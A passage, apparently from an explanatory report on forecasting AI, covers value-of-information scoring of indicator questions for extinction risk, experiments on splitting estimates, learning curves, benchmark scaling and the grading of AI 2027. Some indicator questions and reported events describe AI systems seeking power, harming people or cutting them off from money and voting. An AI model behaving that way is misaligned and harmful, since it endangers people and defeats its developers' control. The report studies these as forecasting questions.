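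Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones. If there were no real difference, chance would produce one at least this large 2.5% of the time (p = .025). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but that result could more easily be due to chance (p = .10).

The scores themselves were low. Interview questions resolving by 2030 averaged only 1.2% of the maximum VOI, and the best question of all reached 6.34%. Some examples:

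| Event | Resolves by | Superforecasters' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | Not rated |
| AI systems cut many people off from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
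| Developers shut down an expensive AI because it sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Expert panel thinks pathogens that could cause extinction will soon be feasible and fairly cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| No AI is both highly capable and aligned (reliably acting as intended) | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence (Metaculus question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
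| AI buys over $1 million of goods and services a year on its own | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |

With so few people, the ranking of individual questions means little. After McCaslin and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, no two questions in the same group and period differed by a statistically significant amount. The 25% score described earlier was one superforecaster's score for the question about AI cutting people off from money and voting, and the other seven averaged about 0.5% on it. Without that one answer, the interview questions resolving by 2030 average about 0.8%, still roughly six times the average for the popular ones.

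The comparison also favoured the interview questions in two ways. Most of them had already done well in a quick round of ratings, partly by the same eight superforecasters, whereas the researchers chose the platform questions mainly for their popularity. The people writing on those platforms also weren't trying to write questions about extinction, and one of the popular questions that scored 0.00% was about language models playing chess. The study is fair evidence that looking for informative questions works better than taking whatever is popular. To find out whether the interviews were worth the extra effort, the researchers would need to compare the interview questions with ones that a good writer had written in an afternoon with the same outcome in mind.

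For the experts, questions resolving by 2030 averaged 0.63% of the maximum, while those resolving between 2040 and 2070 averaged 5.9% (p = .043). The superforecasters' averages for the interview questions were closer together, at 1.2% and 1.5%. The experts may expect the decisive events to come later. If they are right, even a well-chosen set of questions about the next few years would leave most of the argument unsettled.

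None of these scores apply to forecasts of capability. A panel's opinion on pathogens may be relevant to extinction but almost irrelevant to when AI will match top experts. Proof that AI had made programmers ten times as fast could lead someone to expect AGI years sooner without changing their view of the danger, if they expected developers to keep the technology under control. Researchers could use the same method to find indicators for AGI dates, but they would have to ask for new conditional probabilities.

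### Small probabilities and overlapping events

The superforecasters' average probability of extinction was 0.25%, and people have little practice with numbers that small. Their conditional forecasts also have to fit their other forecasts, because P(U|C) can't exceed P(U) divided by P(C). Someone who puts extinction at 0.1% and an indicator at 40%, for example, can't consistently put extinction above 0.25% if the indicator happens. An answer of 0.3% would contradict the other two, even though it seems cautious. Many participants gave incoherent answers of this kind at first, and the survey software prompted them to revise.

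Forecasts this low may also change for reasons unrelated to the indicators. The main survey took place in July 2023. When seven of the superforecasters answered another survey in early 2024, their average probability of extinction had risen to 0.94%, mostly because two of them had raised their estimates about fourfold. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events between the surveys, or thinking through scenarios, may have caused the rise. For 11 of the 13 interview questions, the rise was larger than the superforecasters had said a "yes" would produce.

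Even the direction of an update can be unclear. In comments on a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, a reader was surprised that the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely with an early disaster in which AI takes away people's access to money or voting as without one. Such a disaster would be a sign that AI was dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that the experts might not expect this kind of disaster to provoke a useful response. In the institute's project with opposed groups, worried participants said that disasters that caused many deaths or a lot of damage would lower their estimate of the risk. Forecasters who write a question about "a warning sign" may therefore get updates in opposite directions depending on which warning they describe.

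Indicators also overlap. If an AI has already sought power and its developers have shut it down, a later disaster caused by AI is less surprising, so it adds less information. If two events always happen together, the second adds none. Forecasters therefore can't add the VOI scores of separate questions or multiply the updates.

Multiplying the effects of separate questions can greatly overstate their combined effect, as the early 2024 survey shows. It asked about combinations of four high-scoring questions. When superforecasters rated these separately, the average increase in risk was about 13-fold for AI cutting people off from money and voting, 1.9-fold for pathogens, 23-fold for mass deaths and 2.4-fold for power-seeking. The product is about 1,400-fold, which would raise a probability of 0.25% to far above 100%. When the superforecasters estimated the combinations directly, the risk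 was 10.7 times their average if all four events happened and 0.3 times if none did. Part of the difference comes from a few extreme answers that raised the separate averages.

Asking about combinations of answers avoids this problem, but each added yes-or-no question doubles the number of combinations. Four questions have 16, and ten would have 1,024. McCaslin and colleagues gave this task only to the superforecasters because it was so laborious.

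### Finding good questions at lower cost

The interviews were manageable, and several experts said the format made them think in new ways. Rating the questions was harder. At 20 minutes per question, rating all 75 would have taken each participant 25 hours, and the experts were much less keen on rating than on being interviewed. But filtering the questions quickly risked discarding good ones. The question about AI buying things on its own was picked at random from the bottom half of the early rankings, yet it came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

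McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview and using language models or paid crowds to propose and filter questions. In August 2024, they also put the extinction question on Metaculus with four of the best indicators. Users could forecast the risk of extinction if each indicator occurred and if it didn't, and their forecasts could eventually provide a much larger sample than eight people.

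*Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, 2026) combines these methods in a procedure from RAND and Metaculus. Planners write scenarios, split them into drivers, sub-drivers and signals, turn the signals into questions, and keep the questions with a high VOI. They then use the forecasts to update the scenarios, and reconsider the whole split when an answer contradicts one of their main assumptions. In an example from a summary of the paper, Metaculus's AI mapped questions about how AI will change now that companies sell agents (AIs that carry out tasks on their own) as desktop products. Another RAND paper, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (2026), recommends fitting forecasting questions into methods that intelligence analysts already use, such as scenario planning.

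A language model can produce such a map far faster than researchers can conduct 24 interviews, but it may repeat what people have already written about most. In the conditional trees study, AI harms made up 20% of the topics in the interview questions but only 7% of those on the forecasting sites, so a model trained on the sites could easily miss what worried the experts. With either method, someone still has to estimate P(C) and P(U|C) for each question before calculating its VOI.

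## Does splitting a forecast make it more accurate?

Every split described so far replaces one hard estimate with several that should be easier. Splitting improves accuracy only if the errors in the parts are small enough and don't all go in the same direction.

### How errors combine

Logarithms turn a product into a sum, so they are the convenient scale for a forecast that multiplies drivers. On that scale,

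variance of log(total) = sum of the drivers' variances + 2 × sum of the covariances of all pairs

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far an estimate typically is from the truth. The covariance of two errors is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. It is positive if a forecaster who overestimates one driver tends to overestimate the other too.

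In the earlier case of four drivers, each estimate is typically off by a factor of two, a standard deviation of 0.3 in log₁₀. If the errors are independent, the total variance is 4 × 0.09 = 0.36 and the standard deviation is 0.6, or a factor of about 4. Splitting the forecast is then a large improvement if a direct guess would have been off by a factor of 10.

If every pair of errors instead has a correlation of 0.5, each of the six pairs has a covariance of 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045, and twice the sum of these covariances is 0.54. This raises the total variance to 0.90 and the typical error to a factor of about 9, which removes most of the gain. With a correlation above about 0.6, the direct guess would be more accurate. Adding detail can also make the forecast less accurate. At a correlation of 0.5, a fifth driver as uncertain as the others raises the typical error to a factor of more than 14.

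A shared error distorts a forecast less when the forecast adds the waiting times between milestones than when it multiplies drivers. If a forecaster overestimates each of four drivers by 20%, their product is about twice as large as it should be. If the forecaster overestimates each of four waiting times by 20%, the total wait is only 20% too long. However, adding the median waiting times can introduce a different error.

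These formulas are hard to use for AI because nobody knows the correlations or how far off a direct guess would be. Psychologists have measured both kinds of error by asking questions with known answers.

### Experiments with known answers

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly divided 151 students into two groups. One group answered questions directly, such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. The other estimated the parts, which for the film question were the population, average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those cameras that were Polaroids, the number of packs per owner and the share of film that was colour. The researchers then calculated the answers from these estimates.

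The researchers scored each answer by dividing the larger of the estimate and the truth by the smaller, so a score of 5 means the answer was five times too high or too low. They ran the experiment on three sets of students, which gave 13 comparisons. Splitting the questions improved the median score in 11 of them, made no difference in one and made it slightly worse in one.

Splitting a question helped more when people knew less about the answer. Students could guess the number of American families to within a factor of about 1.3 with either method. Asked how many pounds of tobacco the country produced, 64% of those who guessed directly were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of those who answered the split version. The hardest question was how many postcards Philadelphia schools had sent in for a radio contest. In one set of students, splitting it cut the median error from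 a factor of 831 to a factor of 148, which was still too large for the estimate to be useful.

The researchers had written the splits themselves. When 11 students had to devise their own splits, they did worse than 11 who received a ready-made one, though the difference could be due to chance. AI forecasters also have to devise their own splits.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that splitting helps only with quantities that are both very large and very uncertain. They first looked again at a 1988 experiment. For six such quantities, splitting had cut the typical error from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3. For five smaller and more familiar ones, it had raised the error from 1.8 to 2.3. They then tried ten new questions on 280 people:

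| Question, for the United States unless stated | Correct answer | Direct guess off by a factor of | Split estimate off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
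| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six large quantities, though for shoes and trousers the gain could be chance. It made the estimates worse for three of the four small quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the result for large quantities as roughly a 20-fold improvement, but they got that number by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing one by the other gives a typical improvement of about fourfold.

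Splitting can fail, as it did for the question about Argentina. People disagreed about each part as much as about the answer, and the median guess for one part, the American population, was off by a factor of almost two. So the parts were no easier to estimate than the whole, and multiplying them made the errors larger. Splitting worked for the wheat question, because people could estimate its parts better than the total.

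Even where splitting helps, it mainly prevents enormous errors. Across all ten questions, 10.9% of direct guesses and 9.0% of split estimates were within 10% of the truth. Both groups were far too confident, expecting 38.9% and 32.6% of their answers, respectively, to be that close.

MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends splitting only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the target. It also recommends using several estimators and splitting the same quantity in more than one way. The 1994 experiment suggests a simple way to apply this advice. A research group could give the direct and split versions of a question to about 20 people and use the direct version if its answers vary less. Those answers could still be wrong, because 20 people can share a mistake.

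### From unknown facts to forecasts

All of these questions had answers that someone could have looked up. The parts of a forecast are still in the future, and a single surprise can change several of them at once. A recession, for instance, could reduce spending on AI training, slow the building of chip factories and cut research budgets. Errors in the parts of a forecast may therefore be more strongly correlated than errors in guesses about tobacco, in which case the experiments would exaggerate how much splitting helps a forecast.

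*Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change* (Tessier and Armstrong, 2015) tests splitting on sales data, though the test is not very good. The paper cites a review of 16 earlier studies, all of which found that splitting improved accuracy. In the eight that measured the improvement, errors fell by 35% on average. That average could include questions on which splitting made accuracy worse, as it did with the small quantities in 1994.

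Tessier and Armstrong ran their own test on sales by American hotels and motels in the 1960s. A forecast of future sales needs an estimate of current sales and an estimate of how much they will change. The government's first estimates of current sales were off by 10.5% on average. When Tessier and Armstrong averaged these with estimates from an economic model, the error fell to 4.4%. Starting from the combined estimates reduced forecast errors by 29% with one method of predicting change and by 45% with another.

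They count this as a benefit of splitting, but the gain came from measuring the present better, since both sides of the comparison used the same forecasts of change and differed only in the starting figure. Splitting still helps, because a forecaster who treats the present level as a separate part is more likely to notice that it needs measuring. But the advantage may not last in longer forecasts. With the first method, the better starting figure more than halved the error one year ahead, made no difference at four years and slightly increased the error at five.

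The AI Futures Project's simple uplift model could gain in the same way from a better measurement of today's uplift.

### Why lists of routes push probabilities up

When the headline forecast is a probability, the way people divide up an event can bias their judgement of how likely it is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained one such bias in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In their theory, the judged probability of a hypothesis H, compared with an alternative A, is

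P(H rather than A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s is "support", the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each. Naming the separate cases of an event reminds people of evidence they would otherwise have missed, so the support for the cases adds up to more than the support for the event described as a whole. People tend, for example, to think death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" more likely than death from "natural causes", though the two descriptions cover exactly the same deaths.

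In an invented example, a forecaster has 3 units of support for AGI by 2040 and 7 units against it, which gives a probability of 30%. A colleague asks separately about AGI from larger language models, from a new training method and from anything else. The forecaster gives these three cases 2, 1.5 and 1 units of support, which raises the total for AGI to 4.5 and the probability to 39%. If the colleague had instead listed ways AGI could fail to arrive by 2040, and this had raised the support against it from 7 to 10, the probability would have fallen to 23%. In either case, the forecaster has learned nothing new about the world unless the list included something they had overlooked.

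Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed that unpacking a hypothesis raises its judged probability and unpacking the alternative lowers it. The effect was weaker when people estimated frequencies, but that is little help in forecasting an event that has never happened. A forecaster also can't correct for the effect by always subtracting a few points, because Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, report conditions in which people's probabilities for a complete set of cases add up to less than 100% instead of more. It is safer to list the cases on both sides in similar detail and make their probabilities add up to 100%.

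### Why lists of steps push probabilities down

Yudkowsky has criticized forecasters for the opposite error, which he calls the "multiple stage fallacy". His example is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast about Donald Trump's first presidential campaign, which *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) discusses. Silver counted six stages that Trump had to survive to become the Republican nominee, gave him a 50% chance at each, and multiplied those chances to get about 2%.

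Yudkowsky objected that the probability for each stage should assume success in all the earlier ones. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably much stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. If the six probabilities had been 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90%, the product would have been 13%. The objection would be just as strong if Trump had lost, and his nomination doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things happen.

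Cautious forecasters can make the same error even when they remember the condition. Many people are reluctant to give any step more than an 80% chance. Ten steps at 80% multiply to 11%, whereas ten at 95% multiply to 60%. Each of the lower numbers looks reasonable, and few critics would dispute any one of them.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Suppose a coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The chance of ten heads in a row is one half, because if the first flip is heads, the rest must be too. A forecaster who multiplied ten stand-alone probabilities of one half would get about 0.1%.

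A second mistake is to treat a step as necessary when there is a way around it. If a plan has four steps, each with a 70% chance given the ones before, the plan has a 24% chance of working. But if the outcome would still happen another way in 20% of the cases where the plan fails, the outcome's probability is 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.20, or 39%. This matters a great deal for AI because a list of steps usually describes how current methods would lead to AGI, and researchers who get stuck can change their methods.

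A forecaster who takes this too far can make the reverse error, as *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. Suppose an outcome has ten independent routes, each with a 2% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 18%. If the forecaster rounds each route up to 5%, a seemingly small mistake, the total becomes 40%.

People can also go wrong by not multiplying. Van Gelder notes that psychologists have accused people of failing to multiply the probabilities in a chain of independent events. A project that needs ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, sounds likely to succeed, but its chance is about 35%. So Yudkowsky's argument doesn't justify trusting an overall impression over a calculation. Someone who has multiplied a list of steps should also try dividing the same outcome into the routes that could lead to it, and look for the source of any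 large difference between the two estimates.

### How different methods have predicted energy costs

Energy researchers forecast technology costs with several methods, including learning curves, expert elicitation (asking experts for numbers) and engineering assessments (Gambhir et al., 2021). They can test these methods by comparing the forecasts with what people later paid.

The best-known learning curve is Wright's law, which relates the cost of a technology to how much of it the world has produced so far:

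cost = starting cost × (total production / starting production)^(−b)

Every doubling of total production then cuts the cost by the same percentage, 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate. Under Moore's law, as energy researchers use the name, the cost instead falls by the same percentage every year. Both use one cost curve for the whole technology. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) describes the split version, in which each component has its own curve and the total cost is the sum of the component costs. A component that several technologies share can get cheaper as production of any of them grows.

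Forecasting a technology's cost as a whole or by component can give very different results, even if both versions fit the same early data. Suppose that half the cost of a plant is in a component that gets 20% cheaper with every doubling of cumulative production, and the other half never gets cheaper. The first doubling lowers the total from 100 to 90. Someone who models the whole plant would call this a 10% learning rate and predict a cost of 35 after ten doublings. The component version gives 55, because the half that doesn't improve makes up about 90% of the cost by then.

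*The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines this problem for plants that make hydrogen by splitting water. Their costs include the stack (where the reaction happens), the supporting equipment, and the work of designing and building the plant. The study finds that, even with the same learning rate, defensible assumptions about which parts learn together can give materially different projections. It recommends examining a model's structure as carefully as its learning rates. The same advice applies to the AI Futures Model, whose dates moved by years when its forecasters changed the equations.

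In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng and colleagues compared experts' forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies with forecasts from whole-technology curves. They made the curve forecasts by applying Wright's and Moore's laws to the data available in various past years. The curve forecasts had medians closer to the actual costs than the experts' forecasts did, and their ranges included those costs much more often.

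But every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues attribute this mainly to policies and to social and market forces that changed the whole energy sector. In terms of the variance formula, a common cause moved many of the errors in the same direction. The six technologies are therefore weaker evidence than six independent tests. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from CMCC, a research institute involved in the study, quotes a warning that the results come from one period and from correlated technologies. According to *Clean technology cost projections*, many projections for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic.

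This comparison favours data over opinion, but the winning method didn't split anything into components. Sievert and colleagues did so in a later study, *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*. They asked experts to rate each component's complexity and how much it has to be customized for each site, then converted the ratings into learning rates using data from other technologies. When they checked the method against the past costs of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected and actual ranges overlapped by 83% to 100%.

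That result is promising for splitting, but the researchers already knew how these costs had developed when they tested the method, and a wide enough range will overlap with almost any outcome. The test also doesn't show that forecasting by component is more accurate than using a single curve. It does suggest that it is sensible to have experts describe the technology and to use past data to work out what their description implies for costs.

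### Splitting forecasts of AI benchmark scores

AI developers have a similar problem on a much shorter timescale. Before paying for a large training run, they train small models and try to predict how the large one will score on benchmarks. Many do this in two stages. They first predict the large model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, from its training compute, and then predict its benchmark score from the loss.

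Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tried leaving out the middle stage. They fitted a formula with two adjustable numbers, A and α, for each benchmark:

−log(accuracy) = A / compute^α

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the direct formula to smaller models and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2 percentage points. The direct formula predicted better than the two-stage method. They think the two-stage method did worse because its errors compound from one stage to the next.

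*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives a more specific reason. Benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve as the loss improves, and the model was close to the steepest part, where a tiny error in the first stage becomes a large error in the second. On a standard S-shaped curve, for instance, an input error that changes the predicted score from 50% to 62% in the middle would change it only from 95% to 97% near the top.

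Splitting a benchmark by question difficulty has worked better. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) sorts a benchmark's questions into groups of similar difficulty, extrapolates the groups that behave predictably, and uses them to estimate the score on the full benchmark. The average error was 1.55 percentage points, lower than with any of the methods it was compared with, including direct extrapolation. A single curve fitted to the average score doesn't show that scores on easy questions stop improving while scores on hard ones are only starting to improve.

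*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also found that averages discard useful information. Its neural network predicts scores from a model's past accuracy and its losses on individual pieces of text. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula. The studies used different models and benchmarks, so their error figures can't be compared directly. Together they suggest that separating things that behave differently can make a forecast more accurate, but that predicting an extra intermediate quantity first can make it less accurate.

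### What carries over to AGI dates

Effective compute seems a good candidate for splitting. It is as extreme and unfamiliar a quantity as anything in the 1994 experiment, and people have better evidence about spending, chip prices and software than about the product of the three. The compute that AGI would need may instead be the equivalent of the Argentine immigrants. Cotra's anchors for it are 13 orders of magnitude apart, so it isn't clear that this part is any easier to estimate than the date of AGI.

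Converting compute into years also shrinks the benefit. At the growth rates Epoch AI reports, effective compute rises almost 11-fold a year, so a tenfold error in compute moves the date by about one year. Reducing that error to fourfold, as in the four-driver example, cuts the error in the date by only about five months. At Cotra's slower growth rates, the cut would be about a year.

The step from compute to ability resembles the second stage of a benchmark forecast. But nobody can first fit the S-shaped automation curve in Kwa's model, for example, to smaller AI models. The benchmark studies also predicted the performance of models only a few times larger than those they had measured, whereas AGI forecasts extrapolate by factors of thousands or millions.

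A research group could test splitting on AI questions by randomly assigning forecasters to two groups. One would predict next year's largest training run, time horizon or leading company's revenue directly, and the other would forecast the drivers of the same quantity and combine them by formula. The researchers would score both groups a year later. A third group could consider the same drivers but make a final estimate without the formula, which would show whether any benefit comes from thinking about the parts or from the calculation. The results would apply only to short forecasts, but they would be the first evidence on splitting AI forecasts.

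## How a forecast is checked part by part as time passes

A forecaster can check the parts of a split forecast sooner than the whole, and can learn something from each one. Nobody can yet say whether splitting has made forecasts of AGI more accurate, because AGI hasn't arrived.

To check a forecast part by part, the forecaster has to write down a value for each part, the date it applies to and the source of the measurement. When the date arrives, the forecaster compares the measurement with the forecast, revises any part that was wrong and recalculates the total. Anthropic left out these steps when it predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher put the chance of that at about 6% and wished the company had also predicted the developments leading up to it.

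The AI Futures Project revised the parts of its forecast in this way in April 2026. The forecasters cut their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In a simplified case, if today's horizon were three hours, three working years would be 11 doublings away, which takes 60 months at the old rate. A doubling time of four months cuts the wait to 44 months, and also lowering the target to one year cuts it to 38. So most of the change comes from the doubling time, which METR's next results can confirm or refute. The rest comes from a judgement about the target that nobody can check yet.

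### Errors that cancel and errors that compound

A forecaster who checks only the total may not notice that it was right by luck. In the earlier Kaya identity example, the forecaster expects income per person to grow by 50% and carbon per unit of energy to fall by 20%, and so predicts an 8% fall in emissions. Suppose income grows by only 30% and carbon per unit of energy falls by only 8%. Emissions still fall by about 8%, so the forecast looks accurate. But if income growth reaches 50% in the next period and carbon per unit of energy again falls by only 8%, emissions will rise by 6%.

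Errors can also compound. If income had grown by 70% and carbon per unit of energy had fallen by 8%, emissions would have risen by 20%. Someone who knew only the total might blame the large miss entirely on the energy forecast.

In *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*, Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) checked scenarios used by the United Nations' climate panel part by part, comparing the Kaya factors in them with what happened between 2005 and 2017. Emissions had grown more slowly than in the scenarios, largely because income per person had also grown more slowly. Someone who looked only at emissions might have credited cleaner energy. The difference matters for later decades because slow economic growth and a faster move away from coal have different causes and may not last equally long.

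### Putting newer inputs into older models

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* checked Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts in a similar way and traced most of their error to software efficiency. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quoted its explanation that the total was so far off because several smaller errors were in the same direction as the large one, so nothing offset it. Over five years, the difference between threefold and 1.3-fold annual growth compounds to a factor of about 65.

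Replacing the old growth rates with newer ones moves the date for AGI in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model from about 2040, with its original settings, to the late 2020s or early 2030s. (The median of 2043 came from varying those settings.) Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. If the required increase in effective compute stays the same, the wait shrinks by a factor of

ln(new annual growth) / ln(old annual growth)

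If growth is 10.8-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, the same total increase happens about 1.9 times as fast. A 17-year wait from 2023 then shortens to about nine years and ends in 2032.

This calculation corrects the parts that people have measured but keeps the original estimate of the compute AGI requires, which nobody has measured. Later years still provide some evidence about that requirement, since AGI can't require less compute than developers have already used without producing it. Suppose a forecaster thought the required increase in effective compute was equally likely to be anywhere between zero and ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The median was five, which would take nine years at 3.6-fold annual growth. Three years later, the forecaster learns that annual growth has been 10.8-fold all along. Correcting only the growth rate gives a median wait of 4.8 years from the original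 date. But effective compute has already risen by three orders of magnitude without producing AGI. Ruling out that range raises the median requirement to about 6.5 orders of magnitude and the wait to 6.3 years, so a rerun that corrects only the growth rate gives too early a date.

### Grading AI 2027

The most detailed check of an AI forecast is of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain with numerical predictions attached to its dates. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

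The group expressed each quantitative result as a pace. A pace of 1 means that reality is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast as the scenario. In the simplest case,

pace = time the scenario took to reach a value / time reality took to reach it

OpenAI, for example, was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario's leading company reached $500 billion in June, two or three months later, while OpenAI reached it in October, so its value grew at roughly 0.4 times the predicted pace. If a predicted value hasn't been reached, a forecaster can instead compare actual and predicted progress by the due date. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, AIs gained 2.5 of the predicted 13 percentage points, or about a fifth.

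| Measure | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, compared with a typical run of the original model at the scenario's speed | Pace of 1 | Pace of 1.04 |
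| 80% time horizon, compared with the faulty graph published alongside the scenario | Pace of 1 | Pace of 0.66 |
| Speed-up of AI software research from AI | Rising through 2025 | By the end of 2025, about what the group had originally assumed for the start |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, but probably no training run much larger than that of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 |

The group combined these results into an overall pace of about 65%, but that figure depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where reality was mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group instead combined the results within each category and then across categories, which gives 58% to 66%. It argued that computing power shouldn't dominate the average, because most of the uncertainty is about what abilities a given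 amount of compute will produce. That is a good reason, but the weights would be easier to defend if the group had chosen them before seeing the results.

Outside forecasters made similar mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which people predicted benchmark scores and real-world effects for the same year. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by December, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of AGI companies by about half. The scenario's miss on this benchmark may therefore be due more to the difficulty of predicting the benchmark than to the scenario itself.

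The group judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. Companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants that could book a trip or order food, but the agents struggled to attract users. Coding agents became much more autonomous and earned substantial revenue. By September 2025, Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year. Contrary to the scenario, though, people didn't give coding agents much work through Slack or Teams. Some predictions were easy, such as that companies would have written specifications for how their AIs should behave. Companies already had these when the scenario came out, so the group gave itself little credit for that prediction.

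The scenario also seems to have been wrong about the size of the lead. It put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but the group estimated that the leading American company was at most two months ahead. A reader pointed out that the public now gets new coding models soon after the companies do, whereas the scenario suggested months of secret progress. One of the forecasters agreed and admitted forgetting to mention this. The scenario had also predicted no more unprovoked incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but the group couldn't decide whether that counted, because users had partly provoked it.

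In August 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and put the pace at 70% to 90%. It thought the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. The section on the middle of the year was less accurate. In it, China's government merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a high priority, but the group saw no sign of this. The scenario's leading company had also protected itself against criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the group doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had done so. The largest quantitative miss was public concern about AI, which had not increased at all in the chosen survey.

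### From a pace to a date

To turn a pace into a date, the group stretches the scenario's timetable. It counts from April 2025, or 2025.25, and places the Automated Coder at the start of 2027:

date = 2025.25 + (2027.0 − 2025.25) / pace

At 75% of the scenario's pace, its 1.75 years become 2.33, and the Automated Coder arrives around the start of August 2027. At 60%, they become 2.92 years, which gives March 2028. The August grading's full range of 70% to 90% gives dates between March and October 2027. The February grading's headline figure of 65% gives December 2027, but the 84% median of its individual predictions gives about the end of April 2027, so the choice of average moves the date by seven months.

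Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their mode, the single most likely year, and that their medians were later. Lifland, one of the scenario's main contributors, had a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder at the time, whereas the scenario's speed implied March 2027. By the same arithmetic, his median corresponded to about 40% of the scenario's pace. A grade of 65% therefore meant that progress was slower than in the scenario but faster than his median implied.

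The formula also assumes that the pace stays constant, which the group didn't accept for its own forecast in February. A constant 65% would have put the scenario's takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, between late 2027 and mid-2029. But the group expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, and adjusting for this with the AI Futures Model gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

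Taken at face value, the two gradings imply that the pace was already changing. At 65% of the scenario's pace, events would have covered about six months of it by the end of 2025. At an average of 75% since publication, they would have covered a little over 12 months by mid-August 2026. They would therefore have covered more than six months of the scenario in the first seven and a half months of 2026, a pace of nearly 90%. If that pace continued, the Automated Coder would arrive in June 2027, but if it fell to 50%, the date would be January 2028. The pace could easily change by that much, because the scenario speeds up once AI contributes more to research, and an AI company that gets less help from AI than OpenBrain did would fall further behind the scenario every month.

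### What the grades leave open

The apparent rise from 65% to 70–90% compares two different sets of measures. For the August grading, the AI Futures Project removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025 because they were old. It also left out China's largest computing budget for lack of data, and graded AI's effect on research separately for public and internal models. The removals included one of the worst results, SWE-bench, and some of the better ones, the old compute predictions, so their net effect is unclear. If the group had separately graded the measures common to both dates, it could have shown how much progress had sped up.

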